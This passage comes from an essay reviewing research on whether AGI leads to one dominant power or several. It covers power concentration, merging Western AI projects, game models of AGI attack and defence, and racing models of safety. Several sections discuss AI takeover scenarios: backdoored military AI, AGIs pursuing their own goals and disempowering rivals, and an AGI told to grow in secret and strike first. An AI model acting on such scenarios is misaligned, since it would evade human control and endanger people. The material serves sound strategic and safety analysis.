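The essay describes multipolar outcomes as underexplored and possibly the lesser evil, and a list of risks can't support a much stronger conclusion. Several of the replies depend on a single power obeying limits, which obedient AI would make easier for it to ignore.

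Even dictators currently depend on soldiers, police and officials who can desert them. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a ruler with automated forces and an automated bureaucracy would no longer need these people. Automated forces also create new ways to seize power. An insider could plant hidden instructions in the AI that runs the army, or an enemy could take over that AI through a cyberattack. Leaders already in office could turn the army on their opponents, and a company at the technological frontier might build its own army.

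AI could also make a seizure of power last. A regime could save a snapshot of a perfectly loyal model and keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies, so that its workers never became disloyal. It would find dissenters with AI lie detection and surveillance. Advances in neuroscience might even let people make their own beliefs, or their children's, permanent. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that a world government would face no competition from other states, so its constitution could survive for an extremely long time.

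Most of these techniques would work just as well inside one of several rival states. A world of five powers might consist of five permanent dictatorships, each with a loyal robot army and too strong for the others to overthrow. Their rivalry could still help people a little, by giving refugees somewhere to go or by showing citizens that life is better elsewhere, but it wouldn't give citizens a way to remove their rulers. The powers could also lock in a bargain among themselves. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine "treaty bots" that enforce an agreement indefinitely, even if both sides come to regret it. So the number of independent centres of power within a country may matter more to its citizens than the number in the world.

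A unipolar order could also be democratic or limited by a constitution, but Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop a centralised project from ignoring its checks and balances once it has enormous power. One possible answer is to have the AI obey a constitution rather than a person, refuse orders that violate it, and accept amendments only when several independent bodies approve. The same technique that keeps a dictator's machines loyal for centuries would then keep them loyal to the constitution. This approach would also preserve the drafters' mistakes, and it would work only if nobody had hidden a different loyalty in the AI during training.

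Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *AI, centralization, and the One Ring*, suggests that people behave well largely because they depend on others of roughly equal power, and that power corrupts by removing this dependence. He thinks a dominant AI project would escape this pressure. He compares such a project to Tolkien's One Ring, which gives its wearer control over everyone else and ruins those who use it for good. Even if the project were benevolent, everyone else would be at its mercy, like slaves under a kind master.

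Cotton-Barratt thinks having a few projects instead of one would relieve much of the worry, but they could collude, and even three ("Three Rings") would still be a lot of centralisation. He also considers a single project that trains the best models and licenses them to many companies, which adapt and sell them. Customers could choose between suppliers, but the project could still cut off all the suppliers. His essay is deliberately one-sided, and he allows that one project might be the best option available.

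Having several projects doesn't guarantee that outsiders can check them. The computer scientist Andy Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, objects that a handful of private companies are coming to decide, on safety grounds, who can work at the frontier. He takes the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously and doesn't want unconditional openness. He wants a shared research effort with enough money and computing power to compete. That would let people outside the companies find faults, which a monopoly or a closed group of five has little reason to allow. Belshaw, in *The concentration of power in AI labs*, summarises Alex Chalmers's argument that decentralisation works only within a framework for coordinating the parties and intervening when things go wrong.

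### One Western project or several

A practical version of the question is whether to merge the Western AGI projects. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). Merging the Western projects would not in itself make the world unipolar, because China's would remain. Hadshar and Davidson examine how a merger would affect racing, the concentration of power and information security.

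Merging Western developers into one project would reduce racing among them, but perhaps by less than one would expect. Teams inside the project could still compete, and regulation could restrain separate companies without merging them. Competition also improves safety in some ways. Companies examine one another's systems, and they publish safety research to look responsible. They may also build safer products if customers want them and can tell which ones are safer. Hadshar and Davidson don't know whether these effects outweigh the pressure to cut corners.

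The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling all Western chips should speed up American progress and lengthen the American lead, which would leave more time to pause later. For example, if the United States is 12 months ahead and pooling saves it six months, the lead grows to 18. But if China responds by pooling its own resources and saves eight months, the lead shrinks to ten. Bureaucracy and lost innovation could slow the American project, and China might try to slow it further, for instance by blockading Taiwan. The government might also find it politically hard to pause a project it founded to beat China, however long the lead.

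Hadshar and Davidson are more confident that merging would concentrate power. No other Western developer would have the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing. A monopoly would also face less pressure to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have weaker AI. And the project would become closer to the government than any of several companies could, since there is only one president to deal with. They can't say how large the difference would be. Power might become very concentrated with several projects too, and a good design could reduce the effects of having only one. For example, many companies could sell adapted versions of the project's models, and the law could bar it from lobbying or investing in the media. They consider such rules fragile, because competing companies sell access to survive, whereas a monopoly would do so only as long as the policy lasted.

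The main information security worry is theft of the model weights, the trained numbers that make up an AI, because anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the system. A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and could use the government's best protection. But it would attract more serious attacks, and sooner. A very large project might also have as many employees and buildings to guard as several small ones together.

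As a rough calculation, if each of three projects independently has a 10% chance of having its weights stolen in a year, the chance of at least one theft is 27%. A merged project would be safer unless stronger attacks raised its risk from 10% to more than 27%. That margin seems ample against criminals, but maybe not against a determined state. Hadshar and Davidson similarly think that merging is more likely to keep the technology from less capable thieves than from China, which has the resources and the strongest reason to steal it.

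They tentatively conclude that centralising would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power. They expect that China would speed up and try harder to steal the weights, which would cancel most of the benefits. They also expect that the US government could regulate and protect several projects reasonably well. They call their work a rough research note, and their firmest conclusion is that nobody should be very confident that centralising would be good.

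They list several ways they could be wrong. China may lack the chips to respond, or regulation of separate companies may fail. They put the chance of doom from misalignment below 10%, lower than many people do. Someone with a much higher estimate should care more about racing, but this supports merging only if merging reduces racing overall.

Hadshar and Davidson's argument relies heavily on the American government. It has to be good enough to regulate several AI companies, yet they don't trust it to control a single one. These positions are consistent, because a government can set security standards without commanding the AI itself. But a state that can inspect every developer and approve every large training run already has some of the power it would need to take those developers over. Hadshar and Davidson acknowledge that both arrangements work well only if the same government does its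 job well.

Hadshar and Davidson argue that a single project isn't inevitable, contrary to the belief that leads some people to favour planning for one. Rising training costs point to fewer projects, but the market can support two if revenue from AGI is more than twice the cost of training it. Governments can also work through defence contracts instead of nationalising AI projects. And they think regulators could stop a leader from gaining a decisive advantage, for example by making it sell competitors the weights of models that took a tenth as much effective computing power to train. However, every sale would create another place from which someone could steal a dangerous system, and the requirement would have to come into force while the government is still stronger than the developer.

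Hadshar and Davidson conclude that the quality of the arrangement matters more than the number of projects. A single project could do only safety tests and the first stage of training, then share models nearly as good as its best with private companies. Alternatively, several companies could compete but need a central body's approval to train a much more capable AI. These two proposals are closer to each other than either is to an unregulated race or an unaccountable monopoly.

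### If the first AGI project becomes a world government

William MacAskill's *AGI and World Government* (Forethought, 2026), which he presents as work in progress, considers a more extreme possibility, in which the first project to build AGI could become a world government without anyone having planned it. If alignment is possible, the project has to decide what the AI will obey. The obvious choice is to give the project's governing board the final say wherever the written rules are unclear or need changing. The board then controls the AGI and every system the AGI goes on to build. If AGI quickly leads to superintelligence, the project may be able to automate nearly the whole economy, disarm other militaries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building a rival. Whether to hand power back would be the project's own decision.

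The argument holds only if the intelligence explosion is fast, long-lasting and largely confined to one project. MacAskill says only that current evidence can't rule this out. The outcome also depends on who develops the AI. A private company is least likely to end up ruling the world, because its government starts with far more force and can step in. Other countries could check a state project by threatening war or cutting off the parts it needs to make chips. A coalition of states would be hardest to check, since it could contain the whole chip supply chain and would leave fewer powerful adversaries outside.

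MacAskill nonetheless thinks the possibility strengthens the case for a coalition. He would prefer the first project to belong to several democratic governments, so that the others could resist if one became authoritarian. A company's chief executive, by contrast, could outwit or ignore its board. A coalition makes autocracy less likely, but it also makes a world government more likely, because nobody outside it could stand up to it. That trade-off makes sense if the main danger is one person ending up in charge, but much less sense if any permanent world power is unacceptable.

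More controversially, MacAskill prefers a coalition of democracies to a government of all humanity. One reason is that the United States would probably refuse to give up so much power and might act alone. He also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of respondents approved of government by a strong leader or by the armed forces, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join such a project. Finally, he argues that moving from one ruler to a hundred million voters increases the number of people represented by eight orders of magnitude, whereas moving from hundreds of millions to eight billion adds only about one more.

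That last comparison depends on measuring representation in orders of magnitude. A coalition of 800 million people would still leave out nine-tenths of humanity, who would have to live with its decisions. People in similar countries may also share blind spots. Survey answers about strong leaders don't show how people would vote on a world constitution. MacAskill's reasons support acting without global agreement more strongly than they support the claim that the coalition would represent everyone.

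MacAskill would address the dangers of permanence by making the arrangement temporary. Members would agree in advance to renegotiate it after a set number of years, as the members of the satellite organisation Intelsat did, and would have better AI to help them by then. Each country's share of the vote would be fixed, since a country could otherwise gain power by rapidly creating digital citizens or raising children in artificial wombs. Votes would also be weighted, because with one vote per country, about a hundred small states would each have at least a hundred times as much voting power per person as the United States. MacAskill admits that fixed weights could become very unfair as populations change. The members who did best under the interim rules would also have the strongest reason to block new ones.

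### Attacking the likely winner

Countries outside a leading project may act before they know how it will treat them. MacAskill warns that they could steal its weights, cut corners on safety to catch up, or bomb it. Rendall and colleagues find the reasons for expecting such an attack uncertain. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not eliminate a rival's programme, and bombing data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power, since the leading developers are in the United States and China. It is hard to imagine either country starting a war over what looks like harmless computing.

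But states have fought preventive wars against rising rivals, and the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would become more likely if a rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion. A state might fear losing its nuclear deterrent, for instance if AI could locate its submarines or stop its missiles. James Fearon argues that countermeasures would defeat such methods, but even a mistaken fear could make leaders quick to fire in a crisis. AI capability is also harder to count than aircraft or missiles, so both sides could go to war expecting to win. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

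A government deciding whether to attack a rival can compare the risk of domination with the risk of nuclear war. Suppose it thinks domination would be half as bad as nuclear war. An attack that reduced the chance of domination by 40 percentage points would then seem worthwhile if it carried less than a 20% chance of nuclear war. A government that expected the rival to rule mildly, or thought the attack would delay the rival by only a few months, would accept much less risk. The American nuclear monopoly is a precedent for restraint, though it gave less control than superintelligence might.

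This danger comes from the attempt to reach a unipolar outcome and would mostly disappear once the outcome was secure. In a multipolar world, it can keep returning if several powers grow at different speeds, because each may repeatedly fear that another is about to overtake it and be tempted to strike. Rendall and colleagues want the United States to work on safety and cooperation and to avoid provoking a race with China, which does not yet appear bent on one.

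MacAskill would have the project offer outsiders major benefits and credible reassurance that their sovereignty is safe. The reassurance is harder to provide, because outsiders have little reason to trust a promise the project will soon be able to break unless they can see how the AI works or hold something the project needs.

### Can several obedient AIs keep the peace?

Herd thinks a world of many obedient AGIs would end in extinction or a permanent dystopia. In his scenario, nobody takes a decisive step to prevent everyone else from building AGI (a "pivotal act"), so more and more people control AGIs that can improve themselves. Sooner or later, someone tells their AGI to hide, build self-replicating factories underground or in space, become more intelligent and attack without warning. Whoever does this first probably wins. Herd compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma with many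 players, played only once. Each player gains by betraying the rest, whatever the others do, although everyone would be better off if they all cooperated.

The comparison holds only if a surprise attack can disarm every rival. If even one of them could retaliate with devastating force, the best response to peaceful neighbours would be to stay peaceful. Suppose an attacker has a 90% chance of disarming any given rival, independently of the others. Its chance of disarming all of them is 90% with one rival, 66% with four, and almost zero with 99. A rational attacker should therefore find the world harder to take over when it has more rivals. Assuming independence may be too optimistic, however, because a flaw in widely used software or a new pathogen could defeat every rival at once.

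Having more AGI holders offers no such protection from people who don't care about retaliation. If each holder has a 1% chance per year of ordering a suicidal attack, the annual risk of at least one attack is about 5% with five holders and 63% with a hundred. Herd reaches a similar conclusion by different reasoning. After discussing the argument with readers, he conceded that a handful of superintelligences under a few governments might survive for a while, though not indefinitely. He compared this to the nuclear standoff, which the world has survived so far with only nine participants.

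Secret growth is another weak point. Suppose a rogue project began with 1% of the world's AI capacity and doubled it every six months, while everyone else doubled theirs every year. It would take about six and a half years to catch up and would need energy, materials and machinery that others might notice. It could strike much earlier if a small force were enough. Eli Tyre, whose analysis Herd cites, argues that the danger depends on whether such an early strike is possible. For that, the decisive weapons must favour the attacker or the more intelligent side, and someone must be able to develop and use them cheaply or quietly. Tyre expects such weapons because aggressors will look for them. That makes the worry reasonable but does not establish that such weapons exist.

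Herd also assumes fairly slow progress, which helps the defenders somewhat. Before AGI became widespread, people would see AI disrupt jobs, elections and warfare, and governments would have reason to restrict who could own it. Herd hopes that the first groups to control superhuman AI will recognise the danger and declare a moratorium, sharing the benefits to bring other governments in and using their AIs to enforce it. He also mentions universal surveillance by a loose coalition, perhaps with encryption that preserves some privacy. If members could no longer leave such a coalition and defend themselves, it would be a single pole with several governments in charge. So far as Herd's argument succeeds, it therefore supports limiting the number of holders and binding them together, but it doesn't settle whether one of them should rule the rest.

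## Game models of attack, defence and racing

The surprise attack in Herd's scenario works only if it comes before the victims can protect themselves. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein built their Lag-Attack-Defense model to work out when one AGI would succeed in such an attack on another.

In the simplest version there are two AGIs, and the first always attacks while the second always defends. Each goes through a "takeoff", which starts when the AI comes into existence and ends when it is pursuing its own goals and can plan and carry out an attack or a defence. An attack permanently disempowers any rival that hasn't finished its defence. Four lengths of time describe the contest:

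- Lag time (LT) runs from the start of the first AGI's takeoff to the start of the second's.
- Takeoff time (TT) is the same for both.
- Attack time (AT) is how long the first AGI needs to plan and carry out an attack.
- Defence time (DT) is how long the second needs to plan and complete a defence.

Start the clock when the first AGI's takeoff begins. It finishes its takeoff at time TT and strikes at TT + AT. The second AGI starts at LT, finishes its takeoff at LT + TT, and completes its defence at LT + TT + DT. The first AGI wins if TT + AT is less than LT + TT + DT. Takeoff time appears on both sides, so it cancels, and the outcome is unipolar when

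AT < LT + DT.

The condition favours the attacker. If an attack takes 180 days and the second AGI is 120 days behind, the defence has to take less than 60 days.

The cancellation is surprising, because many people expect a fast takeoff to produce a single winner. Bostrom argued that the shape of the takeoff matters too. In his example, a project needs nine months to get from human-level AI to a crossover point, after which progress speeds up, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. A leader with a six-month head start reaches strong superintelligence three months before its follower reaches the crossover. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reply that, in their model, an attack's success depends only on whether a defence is in place, so the gap in capability makes no difference. A fast takeoff could still help the leader by shortening the time needed for an attack, but this would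 appear in the model as a change in AT.

### Putting probabilities on the outcome

Nobody knows how long any of these steps would take, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein offer two ways to use the model. One only requires judging how the three times rank from longest to shortest. If the lag or the defence time is longer than the attack time, the outcome must be unipolar. If the attack time is the longest, either outcome is possible. With an attack time of 10 days, for example, a lag of 6 days and a defence time of 5 give a unipolar outcome, but a lag of 4 and a defence time of 3 give a multipolar one.

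One example is someone who expects a lag of months and thinks attack and defence would each take days, with defence taking about half as long as attack.

| Order, longest first | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| LT > AT > DT | 0.70 | Unipolar |
| LT > DT > AT | 0.20 | Unipolar |
| DT > AT > LT | 0.01 | Unipolar |
| DT > LT > AT | 0.01 | Unipolar |
| AT > LT > DT | 0.04 | Either |
| AT > DT > LT | 0.04 | Either |

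The first four rows add up to 0.92, which is a lower bound on the probability of a unipolar outcome. The other 0.08 could be unipolar or multipolar. But 0.90 of the total comes from the two rows with the longest lag, so the result follows mostly from the assumption that the lag lasts months and an attack takes days. Someone who expected close followers and slow attacks would get a much smaller lower bound from the same table.

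The other method assigns a probability distribution to each of the three times. If the times are independent and normally distributed, LT + DT − AT is also normal, and the chance of a unipolar outcome is the chance that it is above zero. Suppose the lag averages 120 days with a standard deviation of 30, the attack time 180 days with a standard deviation of 60, and the defence time 30 days with a standard deviation of 15. The mean of LT + DT − AT is 120 + 30 − 180 = −30 days, and its standard deviation is √(30² + 15² + 60²), or about 69 days. Zero is therefore 0.44 standard deviations above the mean, so the chance of a unipolar outcome is about 33%.

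If the average lag is halved to 60 days, the mean falls to −90 and the chance to about 10%. Other changes to the same example, with the standard deviations left alone, have these effects:

| Change | Mean of LT + DT − AT | Chance of a unipolar outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | −30 days | 33% |
| Lag halved to 60 days | −90 days | 10% |
| Lag doubled to 240 days | +90 days | 90% |
| Defence time halved to 15 days | −45 days | 26% |
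| Defence time doubled to 60 days | 0 days | 50% |
| Attack time halved to 90 days | +60 days | 81% |

A day of lag has the same effect as a day of defence time. Halving the lag has a larger effect here than halving the defence time only because the lag is longer.

The result also depends on how much uncertainty the model assumes. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give an example with a mean lag of 15, attack time of 30 and defence time of 3, in which the chance of a unipolar outcome is only 0.3%. It is that low because the standard deviations are small, at 3, 3 and 1. If they were 10 for the lag and 15 for the attack time, the chance would be about 25%. Wide distributions seem more justified, since nobody has seen one AGI attack another, and they move the probability away from zero and one.

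Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein make a provisional case that defence will probably take longer than attack, although the cybersecurity evidence they draw on is mixed. Attackers seem to have the advantage when both sides invest little. If a system has 100 flaws and each side has time to find one at random, the defender has only a 1% chance of fixing the flaw that the attacker found. But a defender with enough resources to find and fix all 100 can stop the attack however hard the attacker looks. The advantage may therefore shift towards defence as both sides invest more, and AGIs would presumably invest a lot.

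### Letting the AIs choose

Real agents can decide whether to fight. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore add expected utility, the average value of an action's possible results weighted by their probabilities. If p is the leader's estimate of its chance of winning, it attacks when

p × (value of winning) + (1 − p) × (value of failing) > value of not attacking.

Suppose winning is worth 100 to the leader, leaving its rival alone is worth 40, and a failed attack is worth 20. The leader then attacks if it thinks its chance of winning is above 25%. If retaliation lowered the value of a failed attack to −80, the threshold would rise to 67%. If a failed attack was still worth 20 but leaving the rival alone was worth 90, the threshold would be 88%. Either penalties for aggression or goals that are easy to satisfy can therefore prevent an attack that would probably have worked.

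Defenders have a simpler decision, because being caught without a defence is so bad that the second AGI should nearly always prepare one, even if the defence will probably come too late. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that attackers will usually attack and defenders will usually defend unless failure carries a substantial penalty.

In the example with a 33% chance of a unipolar outcome, a leader with a 67% threshold may still attack, because the 33% describes an outsider's uncertainty and the AI may know much more. If it could tell in advance whether its attack would succeed, uncertainty would not deter it, and it would attack in the third of cases where it was going to win.

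The next extension lets the second AGI attack as well. Its earliest attack comes at LT + TT + AT, and the leader can have a defence ready by TT + DT, so an attack on a defending leader succeeds only if LT + AT < DT. The lag now works against the attacker, and with the numbers above, its chance of success is less than one in ten thousand. A leader that chose to attack would also strike first. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore think this option changes little.

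They also think the leader would rarely defend, because a failed attack leaves it about as well off as a successful defence. That is hard to reconcile with deterrence, because defending becomes much more attractive if a failed attack brings heavy retaliation.

### Not knowing who is ahead, and facing several rivals

An AGI may not know whether it is the leader. Suppose it is sure that the gap is about 120 days but thinks it is equally likely to be ahead or behind. Its attack has a 33% chance of success if it is ahead and almost none if it is behind, so its overall chance is about 17%. An AGI that requires a 25% chance of success before attacking would attack if it knew it was ahead, but does not attack under this uncertainty.

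Defence is also more valuable to an AGI that doesn't know whether it is ahead. If it is behind, someone else may already be preparing to attack it, and launching its own attack would leave it unprotected.

Having more than two AGIs favours defence for a related reason. One completed defence works against every attacker in the model, but an AGI that wants to rule alone has to defeat every rival. It must divide its resources among several attacks, which slows each one. Even if it could attack them all at full speed, a 33% chance of beating one rival would fall to an 11% chance of beating two equally close ones, if the results were independent.

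The number of close rivals matters most. If the leader is 120 days ahead of one rival and 240 days ahead of another, it has a 33% chance of beating the first and a 90% chance of beating the second. Its chance of beating both is 30%, so the distant rival lowers its chance of winning by only three percentage points. A hundred small developers two years behind the leader may therefore do less to prevent a unipolar outcome than one developer two months behind.

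These results suggest several ways to make a multipolar outcome more likely, including having more AGI projects and giving each AI less information about its rivals. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein are wary of encouraging more projects, because more projects would also make it harder for humanity to decide not to build power-seeking AGIs, or to detect and disable them. They are more confident in raising the penalty for failed attacks and keeping AGIs unsure of their position.

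### How much depends on the assumptions

Equal takeoff times are essential to the cancellation. If the leader's takeoff lasts TT₁ and the follower's lasts TT₂, the condition for a unipolar outcome becomes

AT < LT + DT + (TT₂ − TT₁).

A follower may go through takeoff faster than the leader because it can copy the leader's methods. The length of takeoff then matters, because the same percentage difference in speed saves more days in a longer takeoff. If takeoff lasts 400 days and the follower is 10% quicker, it gains 40 days, and the chance of a unipolar outcome in the example falls from 33% to 15%. If takeoff lasts 20 days, it gains only two days, and the chance barely changes.

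Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention that alignment could slow an AI down, which they call an "alignment tax". A leader that spent 60 extra days testing its AI before release would lose 60 days of its lead, and its chance of becoming the only power would drop to 10%. A reckless leader would skip the testing and keep its lead. So the least careful developers may be the most likely to achieve a unipolar outcome.

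The assumption that attacks are permanent favours unipolar outcomes. Suppose an attack wrecks a rival's computers, but the rival restores them from backups after 60 days and then needs 30 days to build a defence. The attacker would have to strike again within those 90 days to stop it. If every attack took 180 days to prepare, the victim would recover and survive. The model also treats a completed defence as permanent, which favours multipolar outcomes. If the leader had a 5% chance each year of finding a way through the defence, its chance of doing so within 20 years would be 64%.

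Conflict is also less predictable than it is in the model. Economists often describe it with a contest success function, which turns each side's resources into a probability of winning. In one version, the leader's chance is C₁ᵐ / (C₁ᵐ + C₂ᵐ), where C₁ and C₂ are the amounts of computing power the leader and its rival devote to the conflict and m measures how much an advantage matters. A leader that devotes twice as much as its rival has a 67% chance of winning if m is 1, and an 89% chance if m is 3. Bostrom's argument would apply in a model like this because, as Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge, the shape of takeoff would matter again. A faster-growing leader would have a larger advantage when the fighting started.

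A leader could also hold its rivals back without destroying them. One premise of *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the think tank IAPS about deterring the builders of superintelligence, is that a country with a large enough lead could interfere with its adversaries' AI development. Each day of delay would add a day to their lag. Sabotage by a follower would work against the leader by lengthening its takeoff.

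### Coalitions against the leader

The multi-agent version of the model treats each AGI as acting alone, but weaker AIs could combine. A leader that can beat any single rival may be unable to beat several at once. Suppose the leader has 30 units of strength and each of four rivals has 20. With m set to 3, the formula above gives the leader a 77% chance of beating one rival, 30% against two together, and 5% against all four.

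The leader's rivals have good reason to ally against it. The leader will be stronger after every victory, so a rival that stays out of the first fight may face a more dangerous opponent later. People who play strategy games of conquest against one another learn this quickly and gang up on whoever is ahead. If the AIs understand their situation as well as these players do, a small early lead may provoke an alliance against the leader instead of bringing it victory.

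A coalition can also share defences. Suppose three rivals trail the leader by 120, 240 and 360 days, and each needs 30 days to build a defence. Acting alone, they would become safe 150, 270 and 390 days after the leader finished its takeoff. An attack on day 180 would destroy the second and third. If the first rival gave the others its defence before the attack, in a form they could use before finishing their own takeoffs, the attack would fail against all three.

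But coalitions are slow to form and easy to break. Each member would like the others to do the fighting. The leader can offer one of them a share of the spoils, or attack before they have agreed on anything. The members also have to trust one another with information about their defences that a traitor could use. And the coalition can contain the leader only until the leader outgrows all of its members combined. The argument is therefore a much stronger reason to think that a leader would struggle over several years to turn a modest advantage into domination than to think that anyone could stop a surprise attack in the first few weeks.

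### Racing to the Precipice

The Lag-Attack-Defense model starts once the AGIs exist. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) studies the competition to build the first AGI, particularly how much safety the competitors would give up for speed.

"Racing to the Precipice" models n teams racing to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity". If e is 0, the team doesn't mind which team succeeds, while if e is 1, it considers a rival's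 success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. They consider three situations that differ in what the teams know.

In one case, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All n teams then choose the same safety level, s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If a team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth se to it, so this raises its expected payoff by εse/μ. But a disaster also becomes more likely in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. These effects cancel when s = μ/(en). The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

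When all teams know each other's capability, only the gap Δ between the top two matters. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by reducing its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. These are equal when s = Δ/e, so this is the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken, up to complete safety. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.2, for example, the leader chooses a safety level of 20%, and the risk of disaster is 80%.

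In the remaining case, each team knows only its own capability. A team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take greater risks.

When μ is 1, the whole range of capability counts for as much as the difference between complete safety and none. The paper's formulas then give the following risks of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
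|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Higher enmity never makes the race less dangerous. Adding teams usually makes it more dangerous, because the leader is likely to have a closer rival. The average gap between the top two teams is μ/3 when there are two teams and μ/6 when there are five.

Adding teams can instead lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. With e at 0.5 and μ at 5, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 3% to 1.3%. Only weak teams cut corners in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

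Less intuitively, the risk is lowest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, because a team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting corners would help. Whether public information is riskier than private information depends on the model's other parameters. With two teams, e at 1 and μ at 3, the risk is 15% if each team knows only its own capability and 30% if both teams know both capabilities. With μ at 1 and e at 0.5, public information is safer.

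These figures describe disaster as the model defines it, not the actual risk from AI. The model is mainly useful for showing how sensible teams that all want to avoid disaster can still make one likely.

### What later racing models changed

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the team with the highest score wins, however small its margin. A slightly better real project can still lose through bad luck. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) replaced this rule with a probability of winning that depends on a number they call decisiveness. If one of two states has a performance advantage of 0.1, it has a 52% chance of winning when decisiveness is 1, 65% when it is 6, and over 99% when it is 50.

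More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because giving up a little safety then makes a much bigger difference to who wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness is high. In one of their examples, the two are equally risky at a decisiveness of 6. Below that, the race is safer if states know each other's capabilities, because states that find they are far apart compete less hard. Complete ignorance is still at least as safe as each state knowing only its own capability.

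They also consider the possibility that the loser's work causes a disaster, for instance through dangerous tests during the race. This makes the race riskier, because each state bears part of the burden of caution while both benefit from it. The added risk is important for multipolar outcomes, in which several developers go on to release powerful systems.

Other researchers let the teams decide more than once. *To regulate or not* (2019) models the race as a series of rounds in which teams share the income from their current AI products in proportion to their speed. A team can develop safely or unsafely, and an unsafe team that gets caught earns nothing in that round. Suppose there are two teams and unsafe development is twice as fast. A team that develops unsafely while its rival develops safely will get two-thirds of the income instead of half, unless it is caught. On income alone, this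 is worthwhile only if the chance of getting caught is below 25%. The prize for finishing first would raise that threshold, and the risk of disaster would lower it.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the original model to examine a promise by developers to share exceptionally large profits. If the losers receive part of the prize, losing is less bad for them, which should have much the same effect as lower enmity.

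Repeated decisions also allow restraint, provided that each side can see what the other does. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that advance a risky technology until they choose to stop for good. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, both stop at a limited level of risk, though they may go further than a monopolist would. If they find out too slowly, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. The same can happen if each firm isn't confident enough that the other is rational. Faster monitoring doesn't always help, because it can tempt a firm to wait for its rival to stop first.

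In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can pause and resume AI development while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible only when the most capable AI gets ahead of safety research. Suppose each firm's profits would grow by 20% a year if both raced, and by 10% if both kept pace with safety research. If racing carries a constant risk of disaster, pacing is better for both firms when that risk is above 10% a year. Even then, each firm may race because it expects the other to. Fudenberg and Koh find that, of the two patterns, only racing can last when the risk is low, either can last when it is intermediate, and only pacing can last when it is high. Pacing is harder when firms can hide new capabilities, because a firm can then build up a lead before its rival responds.

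This conflicts with the Lag-Attack-Defense model, in which AGIs are less likely to attack if they don't know who is ahead. Secrecy could discourage a first strike but also prevent developers from trusting one another enough to slow down. Inspectors might confirm that a developer had paused without revealing exactly how capable its systems were, which would preserve some of the deterrence and some of the trust. But firms that hide their internal progress could break a pacing agreement unnoticed.

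*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much racing speeds up AI development and raises the chance of catastrophe. In its main example, three labs race from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts in every field. They take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they followed a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to about 4%. The labs race because arriving earlier improves their odds of winning the commercial prize, and each considers only its own share of the added danger.

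The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the competition so that the labs would race at the assumed speed. His model therefore doesn't predict that labs will race this fast. It shows why one lab's restraint may achieve little, since its rivals only partly match its slowdown. He also finds that additional labs give each lab more reason to hurry if the total danger at a given pace of research stays the same. If every additional lab adds its own danger, each lab may slow down, but the overall risk still rises in his examples.

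People behave somewhat like the competitors in these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants based their choices on what their opponent had just done and on who was ahead, and those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. A laboratory game has none of the consequences of real AI development, but the result suggests that a large gap doesn't necessarily make the one behind give up.

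### The double effect of a shorter lag

In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, a shorter lag between leader and follower makes a multipolar outcome more likely, because the follower has more time to prepare a defence. In *Racing to the Precipice*, when two teams know each other's capabilities, a smaller gap between them leads the leader to take fewer safety precautions. Someone who favours multipolar outcomes because they seem safer could therefore make the world more dangerous by helping followers catch up.

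To compare the two models, we assume that a team would save 240 days by abandoning all its safety work, so a lead of 120 days corresponds to a Δ of 0.5. The unipolar column uses the same attack and defence times as before.

| Average lag | Chance of a unipolar outcome | Disaster risk, enmity 1 | Disaster risk, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
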